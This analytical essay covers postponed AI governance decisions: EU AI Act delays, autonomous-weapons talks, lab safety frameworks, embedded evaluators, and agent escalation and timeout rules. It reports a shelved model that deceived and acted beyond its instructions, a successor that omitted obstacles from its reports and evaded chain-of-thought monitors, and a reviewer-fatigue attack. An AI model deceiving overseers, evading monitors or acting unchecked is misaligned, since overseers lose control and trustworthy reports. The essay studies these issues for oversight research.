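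For some high-risk systems, however, the delay may never end. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system already on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the new duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The 2024 Act had a similar exemption, but with a cut-off in August 2026. A hiring tool first sold to private employers in March 2027 would have had to meet the requirements under the old dates, but now it may never have to. Providers update their software often, so many will probably lose the exemption eventually, but those who want to keep it have a reason to sell early and change little.

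### One standard, and nine areas without one

The committee has finished one of the standards. EN 18286 covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, with effect from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting and helped write the standard, expects it to strengthen safeguards (CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026)).

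The presumption of compliance extends only to the duties that a standard covers. When the European Parliament updated its guide on 21 October 2026, the other requested standards were still in development. That leaves nine of the ten areas without a cited standard:

- risk management
- quality and governance of data
- record keeping
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
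- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system complies

EN 18286 suggests how long the other standards may take. The working group agreed unanimously on its draft on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. The citation took effect exactly one year after the working group agreed on the draft. At that pace, the Commission would cite a draft agreed in December 2026 just as the duties for stand-alone systems begin, and companies would again have no time to apply it. This forecast is uncertain because it relies on one standard, and some of the others may already be further along. But in November 2025, according to ETUC, the group working on risk management was still going through requests to reconsider parts of its text, and the groups on data and bias did not expect working drafts until December.

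If standards are missing again in 2027, the EU will have to choose between starting the duties without them and postponing once more. By default, the duties will start on the fixed dates, but legislators can still change those dates again, as Colorado's did.

### Did Europe need the delay?

Parliament and the Council justified the new dates by saying that the missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Some AI systems must be assessed by an independent body before they can go on sale, and a national authority has to approve that body first. Many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, so a provider in one of those countries could have met every other requirement and still had nobody able to certify its product. Hanane Taidi, who heads the trade association of these assessors, said that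 the system could not fully function until the authorities were in place (Armangau, in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*).

Missing standards are a weaker reason for delay, because harmonised standards are voluntary and the law could have applied without them. Companies would have faced more legal uncertainty, and small ones would have found it harder to pay for their own solutions, but large companies with legal and technical staff could have begun complying.

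Consumer groups thought the Commission's proposal weakened protection. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person knowing. Agustín Reyna of the consumer organisation BEUC called the plan deregulation almost entirely for the benefit of big technology companies. They were criticising not only the delay but a wider package that also proposed changes to data protection law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for Amazon, Apple and Google among others, welcomed the delay and asked for bolder changes.

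According to its own text, the final regulation does not lower the level of protection. This is hard to reconcile with the delay, because a person who applies for a job or a loan in early 2027 will have none of the high-risk safeguards, although older discrimination and data protection laws will still apply. The regulation also changed some duties permanently. Companies once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The new definition of "safety component" is narrower and excludes AI meant only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people.

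Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) criticises the delay from the opposite side in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that Brussels has only gained time. If the duties themselves are excessive, better standards will not fix them, because standards only explain how to meet duties. In that case, companies will face the same law in December 2027, with more guidance.

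Raposo and the consumer groups disagree about what a good law would contain, but both can be right that the delay does not settle that question. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what the EU does with the time. Finished standards and working national authorities would address the official reasons for waiting, but they would not address Raposo's objection or make up for the protection people went without in the meantime.

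The EU could also have postponed only the harder duties. Some of the postponed duties need little technical guidance, such as telling people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Starting that duty in August 2026 would have met part of Norwood's concern. Companies could have objected that they did not yet know for certain which systems counted as high-risk, because the Commission's guidelines were late. That objection is fair for borderline cases, but hardly for a tool that sorts job applications, which the Act names as high-risk.

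### Twelve years of talks about autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts specific kinds of weapons. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to formulate by consensus the elements of a possible instrument, and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The experts adopted a report in September. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls it heavily watered down.

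The conference ran from 16 to 20 November. A dispute over the rights of observers stalled the first day (Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026)). By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028. The text then changed, according to Løvold.

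| When | What states would do next |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to spell out existing law and add rules where appropriate |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
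| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus |

Each change was a concession by the majority, much as one would expect from the veto example. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. A delegate can't decide without instructions, but the government that withheld them can, so the delegate's lack of authority doesn't excuse the state. Løvold, who favours a treaty, holds the United States responsible as well, for helping to weaken the text earlier in the week.

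The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended after a night of bargaining, and the instrument that states will now work on may carry no legal obligations (Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a report in the Guardian). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028. The states' task has changed from formulating elements of an instrument in 2023 to elaborating the instrument itself in 2026. That is a small step forward, but the main question of whether the instrument will be binding is as open as it was in 2023.

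In the meantime, no treaty sets specific limits on autonomous weapons. The general laws of war still apply, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and some governments may sincerely believe that these laws are enough. States that are developing the weapons can continue, and they have no reason to hurry. Waiting can also make limits harder to agree on later, because armies that depend on such weapons will have more to give up. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, expects the agreement to drag out discussions for years.

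States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the consensus talks. Governments did this for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, after talks under the same convention fell short of what they wanted. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined either ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could take effect much sooner, but at first it would probably not bind the states whose weapons worry its supporters most. Those states do take part in the consensus talks, where they have so far prevented binding rules.

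## What do AI companies' safety reviews postpone?

An AI company can decide by itself when to release a model, whereas states in the United Nations talks need one another's consent. The company can also put off defining a safeguard it has promised or publishing the results of its safety tests. Each of these delays has a different default outcome.

| What the company postpones | What continues in the meantime | Who mainly bears the cost |
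|---|---|---|
| A release | The new model stays off the market, though employees may use it | The company, and customers who would have benefited |
| A promised safeguard or threshold | The company trains and sells models under its existing rules | People whom the models could harm |
| Its findings | Customers use the model without knowing them | Customers, and anyone else trying to judge the risk |

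A company loses sales while it delays a release, so it has a strong reason to end the delay. But delaying a safeguard or a report usually saves the company money or trouble.

### Did OpenAI reject GPT-6.1 Astra or postpone it?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it fell short in *alignment* tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Ray reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. These faults mattered more because, as Gangwar reports, the model's main expected advantage over GPT-6 Astra was working without human help.

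OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI also went ahead with other 6.1 models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives prices for GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

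Whether OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra or postponed it depends on how the model is related to GPT-6.2 Astra. If the newer model is the older one with further training, OpenAI postponed the release until it had fixed the model. If OpenAI started again from an earlier model, it rejected GPT-6.1 Astra for good. A stated condition for release would also suggest postponement, since a company that is only waiting should be able to say what it is waiting for. The best evidence would be both models' scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, with the pass mark OpenAI used each time.

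OpenAI's main published comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra instead. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the new model's *system card*, the company's report on its abilities, tests and risks. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and therefore takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

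OpenAI may have fixed the worst faults of GPT-6.1 Astra, or it may have accepted some of them in the model's successor. Failing to mention obstacles is a mild form of the deception that helped keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, but outsiders can't measure the improvement without the older model's scores. Most plausibly, OpenAI rejected one version and postponed the product by a few weeks.

Two other delays at OpenAI were clearly postponements. In July 2025 the company indefinitely delayed an open-weight model because it could not recall the model after release, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. It released the model less than four weeks later. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, about four weeks after news of its delay, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against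 harmful cyber actions. Waiting had option value in both cases because a release would be hard to undo.

Delaying a model's release does not remove all of its risks, because employees may already be using it. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise during such internal use. A model might, for example, tamper with its successor. If OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, the decision not to release it protected the public from misuse by customers but not from the risks of internal use.

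### Anthropic's undefined safety level

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they could be. An ASL-3 model could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon, so it needs stronger safeguards than ordinary software. When Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, it left ASL-4 undefined, calling it "too far from present systems", but promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

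That postponement was well designed because Anthropic named the event that would end it, and its own rule would keep it from training more dangerous models if the tests were late. Later versions of the policy changed this arrangement.

| Version | What it did about the higher levels |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Promised ASL-4 tests before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model |
| October 2024 | Set out ASL-3 safeguards in detail but left ASL-4 safeguards for later |
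| March 2025 | Named capabilities that would call for more than ASL-3 safeguards, such as substantial help to a state's weapons programme |
| February 2026 | Withdrew the commitment to pause if capabilities outgrew safeguards |

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. By then it had kept part of its promise by describing some of the capabilities that would require ASL-4, but it had still not specified the ASL-4 safeguards. Its policy no longer required it to do so before training ASL-3 models.

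Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports the February 2026 change. Anthropic's reason was competition, because the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them.

### OpenAI's brake and its exceptions

OpenAI's rules give it more reason to define safeguards on time. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capabilities also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

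According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some model work over Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026, only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. OpenAI paused without waiting for its closest rival, which counts against the idea that no company can stop alone. However, one such pause does not show that a company could sustain a long one.

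The framework also has weak points. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI also says "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed and to announce any adjustment. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause because it could let the least careful company set the standard for the others. The promise of an announcement still has some value because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had lowered its requirements.

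OpenAI has since left other safeguards to be defined later. On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, it proposed that developers should have to document safety before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers initial guidelines but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and a framework is still in preparation.

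OpenAI also wants all leading developers to prove that their safeguards work before they pass agreed capability limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal leaves the exact threshold open, so no developer can break the rule until they agree on one.

### The deadline from Seoul

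At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would define the point at which a model's risks became intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Four more companies joined later.

| Company | First framework | Relation to the deadline |
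|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Before the promise |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Before the promise |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Days before the promise |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | February 2025 | Just in time |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, full version in August 2025 | Only the draft was on time |

By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. Companies that published early had mostly done so for their own reasons, so the deadline probably made little difference to them. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), prepared for Paris, could cite a document more than a year old. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are better evidence that the deadline worked.

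xAI's draft applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, which meant by about 10 May, but the revision did not appear until 20 August. In between, on 9 July, the company released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time. The promise was voluntary, so the default was simply that xAI went on selling models without a finished framework.

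The final version did contain thresholds. One allowed xAI to deploy a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A company can meet a deadline with an undemanding rule, so it matters who judges whether the rule is strict enough.

### Safety reports that follow the model

Companies have sometimes published a system card only after people were already using the model. These well-known cases do not show how common the practice is.

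| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

OpenAI at first offered deep research only to its highest-paying subscribers, and published the card when it extended access. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still experimental, although people could use it free of charge within days. Both companies were treating an early release as if it did not quite count. That is reasonable for a small trial, but a user of an "experimental" model needs to know its weaknesses at least as much as a later customer does. OpenAI published no separate card at all for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. (Some American states now set legal deadlines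 for certain safety documents.)

OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the day it released each model. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that six days after that model's release, the company expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, warning that not having observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Customers who read the card on the first day may have trusted the results too much. Still, publishing a card on release day and adding a dated correction is better than publishing a complete card weeks late.

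### What outside evaluators may publish

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require METR to remove a narrow set of details before publishing. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

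OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The agreements, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, let the evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms vary.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Main task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Two public reports. To use what employees say, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own proof |
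| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to |
| Transluce | Assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI sees the report first. No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers, but also publishes findings |

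A short publication delay can be justified. If an evaluator finds a way around a safeguard, OpenAI should have a chance to fix the safeguard before criminals read about the flaw. This reason for delay no longer applies once OpenAI has fixed the problem or had enough time to do so.

The redaction rules seem reasonable on paper. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence for a finding, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. If OpenAI declines to confirm what an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Readers can therefore know when part of the evidence is missing.

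The restriction on internal models is more serious. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its team will have access to at least one such model but cannot publish results about it. If OpenAI shelved that model, as it did GPT-6.1 Astra, the public might never learn what Transluce had found. At least one body with authority, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would still receive the complete findings.

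Even reports that appear on schedule may come too late to affect a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it announced the assessments. Transluce's six weeks of work begin in early December, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work. GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, OpenAI could replace the models Apollo is studying before Apollo finishes. Apollo's findings about OpenAI's training methods and monitors should stay useful for longer.

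OpenAI has arguably also postponed part of the access itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot too. Apollo may therefore be unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

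Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. A pilot is a sensible way to test how outsiders can work with secret material. The fuller assessment in 2027 should show whether OpenAI was preparing to keep the promise or replacing it with a smaller one.

### Would early thresholds have been guesswork?

Companies can defend leaving thresholds undefined by saying that defining them earlier would have meant guessing. Anthropic in effect said this about ASL-4 in 2023. OpenAI's experience gives the defence some support. eWeek reports that OpenAI considers its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

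A rough threshold can still be useful before anyone knows exactly where the danger begins. OpenAI's first framework described a Critical level for cybersecurity when no model was close to it. When Astra approached that level in 2026, the company had a reason to slow down and strengthen its protections. Anthropic likewise applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them, which was possible because it had already worked out what those safeguards were.

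Suppose that one new model in 20 is dangerous, that releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, and that holding back any model for repairs causes a loss of 5. Without a threshold, the expected loss per model is 5. A crude threshold catches 90% of the dangerous models but also stops 30% of the harmless ones. It therefore holds back 33% of all models, for an average loss of 1.65, and the dangerous models it misses add 0.5. The total is 2.15, so the crude threshold is much better than none. If each delay instead causes a loss of 20, the total rises to 7.1, and the company would do better without the threshold. The guesswork defence is therefore convincing only if the loss from false alarms is large compared with the danger. Competition increases that loss, which may be why companies have found it hardest to commit to long pauses.

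Waiting for a better threshold also has to meet the conditions for option value, including a limit on harm in the meantime. Anthropic's 2023 promise met these conditions fairly well, because the company would not train an ASL-3 model before it had defined the tests for the next level. Once the policy dropped that rule, Anthropic could still learn by waiting, but the promise no longer limited the risk while it waited. The February 2026 change also shows that a company may find a commitment too burdensome to keep just as it begins to matter.

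A company that has tested a model already knows the results, so uncertainty about them doesn't justify a late report. It may need time to explain the results properly and remove dangerous details, but it could publish the main scores on the day of release and add the explanation later, as OpenAI did with part of the GPT-6 Astra card.

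## What happens when an AI agent asks and nobody answers?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model would go beyond its instructions without checking with a person. If an agent does check and nobody answers, what happens next depends on a setting that its developer or user chose beforehand.

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing files or paying invoices. An agent *escalates* when it refers an action or question to a human, or another authority, before going on. A *timeout rule* determines what happens when nobody answers a request in time.

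### From request to timeout

Suppose an agent handles complaints for an online shop and wants to refund a customer $800. In a typical design, the refund goes through four steps:

1. The agent, or a separate program that guards it, judges how risky or uncertain the refund is.
2. If the risk is high enough, the system sends a request to an employee who may approve refunds.
3. The agent pauses the refund. It may stop work altogether or turn to other complaints.
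4. The employee approves or rejects the refund, or time runs out and the timeout rule applies.

Some agents ask much more often than others. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks about every action by default, though users can change which actions need approval, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two other common patterns, in which agents either act first and then show a person the results or work alone until they detect a warning sign.

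Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a common rule for the first step. The agent escalates if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a limit. With a limit of $500, the shop's agent has to ask about the $800 refund even if it is certain the customer is right. The rule does not cover requests that nobody answers.

Designers have to add a separate rule for what happens when nobody answers. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), which describes a system for controlling companies' agents, a timeout either ends the action or leaves it on hold, and each organisation chooses which. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives every request a deadline, after which a "safe default" from the organisation's policy applies. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, follows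 an old computer security principle that an action goes ahead only if the system has explicitly allowed it.

The remaining possibility is that the agent goes ahead without an answer. Acting first and reporting afterwards often amounts to the same thing, because the action has already taken effect and stands if nobody reads the report.

Late answers can cause trouble too. Suppose an agent asks to order spare parts, and the manager approves the order a week later, when the company no longer needs them. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves the exact details of the proposed action and resumes from them after approval. The agent therefore can't order anything the manager did not approve, but it may still order the unneeded parts. In *Faramesh* (2026), the system checks an approved action again under current rules and circumstances before carrying it out, so it could stop the order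 if its records showed that the parts had already arrived.

### Two hundred requests and 120 answers

Suppose a company's agents send 200 requests a day, and its reviewers can judge 120. The other 80 go unanswered, and the timeout rule determines what happens to them.

| Timeout rule | Effect each day | After 20 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The system blocks 80 actions | It has blocked 1,600 actions |
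| Approve | 80 actions go ahead unseen | 1,600 actions have gone ahead unseen |
| Hold | The backlog grows by 80 | 1,600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about 13 working days |

In all three cases, the company could say that a person reviews every risky action. But with "approve on timeout", 40% of these actions never get a person's approval. With "hold", the agents' tasks wait in a queue like the complaints in the labour authority's backlog, eventually for so long that the delay has the same effect as a refusal.

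The best rule depends on how many requests are harmful and how much damage they would do. Suppose 5% are harmful, which means an average of 4 of the 80 that go unanswered. "Refuse" then stops 4 harmful actions and 76 harmless ones. "Approve" is better only if a harmful action does less damage, on average, than blocking 19 harmless ones.

Reviewers can change this ratio by taking the riskiest requests first. If 9 of the 10 harmful requests are among the 120 they judge, only 1 of the remaining 80 is harmful, and "approve" is the better default unless that one does more damage than blocking 79 harmless actions. But the company then depends on the program that ranks the requests. If it mistakes a dangerous action for a routine one, the request goes to the end of the queue and the system approves it without review.

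One rule can also have the same effect as another. If the agents resubmit every refused request the next morning, the reviewers face 280 requests on the second day and 360 on the third, as if the system had put them on hold. If the company instead raised the cost limit so that its agents asked only 120 times a day, the other 80 actions would go ahead without review, as they would with "approve on timeout", although the company would at least have chosen which ones.

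The company in this example is deferring a decision if it could hire more reviewers or reduce the number of requests but keeps putting off the choice. The reviewers are not deferring, because they have no time to judge more requests. A timeout rule is better than the Agriculture Secretary's silence about DDT in that somebody has written down what silence will mean, but the agent still gets no reasons. When a person rejects an action in *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent receives the reviewer's explanation and can pass it on to the user. After a timeout, neither the agent nor a customer waiting for a refund can tell whether the refund was wrong or nobody looked at it.

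### What tired reviewers miss

The example assumes that reviewers judge all 120 of their requests equally well. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) examines what happens if they get tired. Turan collected 125 actions that a programming agent might propose, such as deleting files or publishing new code, and deliberately included many difficult ones. Turan judged that 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should never happen. A language model gave the less clear-cut actions a risk score from 0 to 100, and the system sent every action above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer.

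The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches its capacity. Its reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. Turan varied the capacity and the share of actions the system escalated.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the system escalates everything |
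|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, asking about everything is more dangerous than asking about roughly two-thirds of the actions. Turan notes that this follows from the assumption about fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The high failure rates also reflect the difficult set of actions. The simulation still shows that a company can't judge the safety of its system by counting the actions it sends to a person.

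Under the same assumption, suppose the company with 200 requests a day has four reviewers, each fully reliable for 30 requests, and tells them to clear the whole queue. Each now handles 50. A reviewer's chance of approving a harmful action reaches 40% by the last request and averages about 8% over the day. On a typical day, fewer than one of the 10 harmful actions gets through, compared with 4 under "approve on timeout". Hurried review is much better than none in this example. But the company's records will show that a person approved every action taken, so the overload may go unnoticed.

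An attacker can exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a system that escalates 88% of routine actions gives the attacker a 40% chance of success after only 50 harmless actions. At 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. An attacker who knows that the system approves on timeout may only need to fill the reviewers' day. If the system refuses on timeout, the same flood would instead block the company's ordinary work.

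Computer scientists have long studied when a model should hand a case to a person. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel described *learning to defer*, in which a model learns to hand over cases that a human expert is likely to judge better. According to Turan, most later work assumed that the expert's accuracy never changes. The DeCCaF method limits how many cases each expert receives and accounts for some mistakes being worse than others. Another method, FALCON, also models how experts tire.

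### Does reviewing make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent produces plans, messages and results faster than its user can read them, but can't continue until the user approves the next step. Users therefore get into the habit of approving, which they call "approval fatigue". They also argue that people who no longer do the work themselves may, over time, lose the skill they need to judge it. Developers could make this worse by treating approvals as evidence of good work when they train new agents, because the agents might then learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept.

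Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise partway through a longer plan. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, since users seldom study each detail and the explanations may be wrong. Their argument is strongest for short-term fatigue. The evidence that people lose skills comes largely from other kinds of automation and AI tools, and they describe the effect on training as a risk but have not measured it.

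They give no figures for how often users approve agents' requests. A high approval rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because if 95% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 95% of them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest more revealing measures. A company can plant known errors among the requests and count how many its reviewers catch, or check whether reviewers spend less and less time on each request while approving just as many. They admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

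Their other proposals include giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks, and showing them related actions together. Grouping related actions could also help with the unanswered requests. If the 200 requests came in 100 related pairs, and judging a pair took no longer than judging a single request, the reviewers could finish them all.

### Agents that ask too often or too seldom

A system could also reduce the queue by asking only when it needs to, but Turan's results suggest that this is hard. To let no dangerous action through, the system had to escalate nearly every safe one too, and a stronger model did only slightly better. Turan assumed that allowing one of the worst actions was 50 times as bad as asking unnecessarily. With a smaller penalty, the system could have asked less often.

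People may not agree on which requests are unnecessary. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Real reviewers might differ more or less than this, but a company would still have to decide how much risk to accept before it could say that its agents ask too often.

Other agents carry on when they should have asked. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office vending machine in 2025. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

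Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the first version could not recognise its own limits. This is a problem for any rule that tells an agent to ask when its confidence is low, because an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask. A cost limit is more dependable, since an ordinary program can check the price of a PlayStation. But a limit of $500 per action would not stop an agent from losing $10 on each of a hundred sales, so the company would also need a limit on total losses.

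### Do language models prefer to do nothing?

Even an agent that recognises a difficult choice may lean towards leaving things as they are. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested whether language models share people's omission bias, or preference for inaction. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes their four studies. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas. The models recommended inaction more often than the Americans did, even when acting might have helped more people. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

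Both tendencies remained when Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas for a second study with 474 new participants, and when they used everyday conflicts from Reddit. In the last study they compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained to be a helpful chatbot, one without that training, and one trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases. Training a model to behave well in conversation may therefore cause the bias, although this comparison covers only one family of models.

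In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested more models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it painlessly. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the model must decide whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must decide whether to stop the friend. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other, so its answers follow the default rather than a view about the deer. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias, and they call answering "yes" both times action bias.

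| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | Under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

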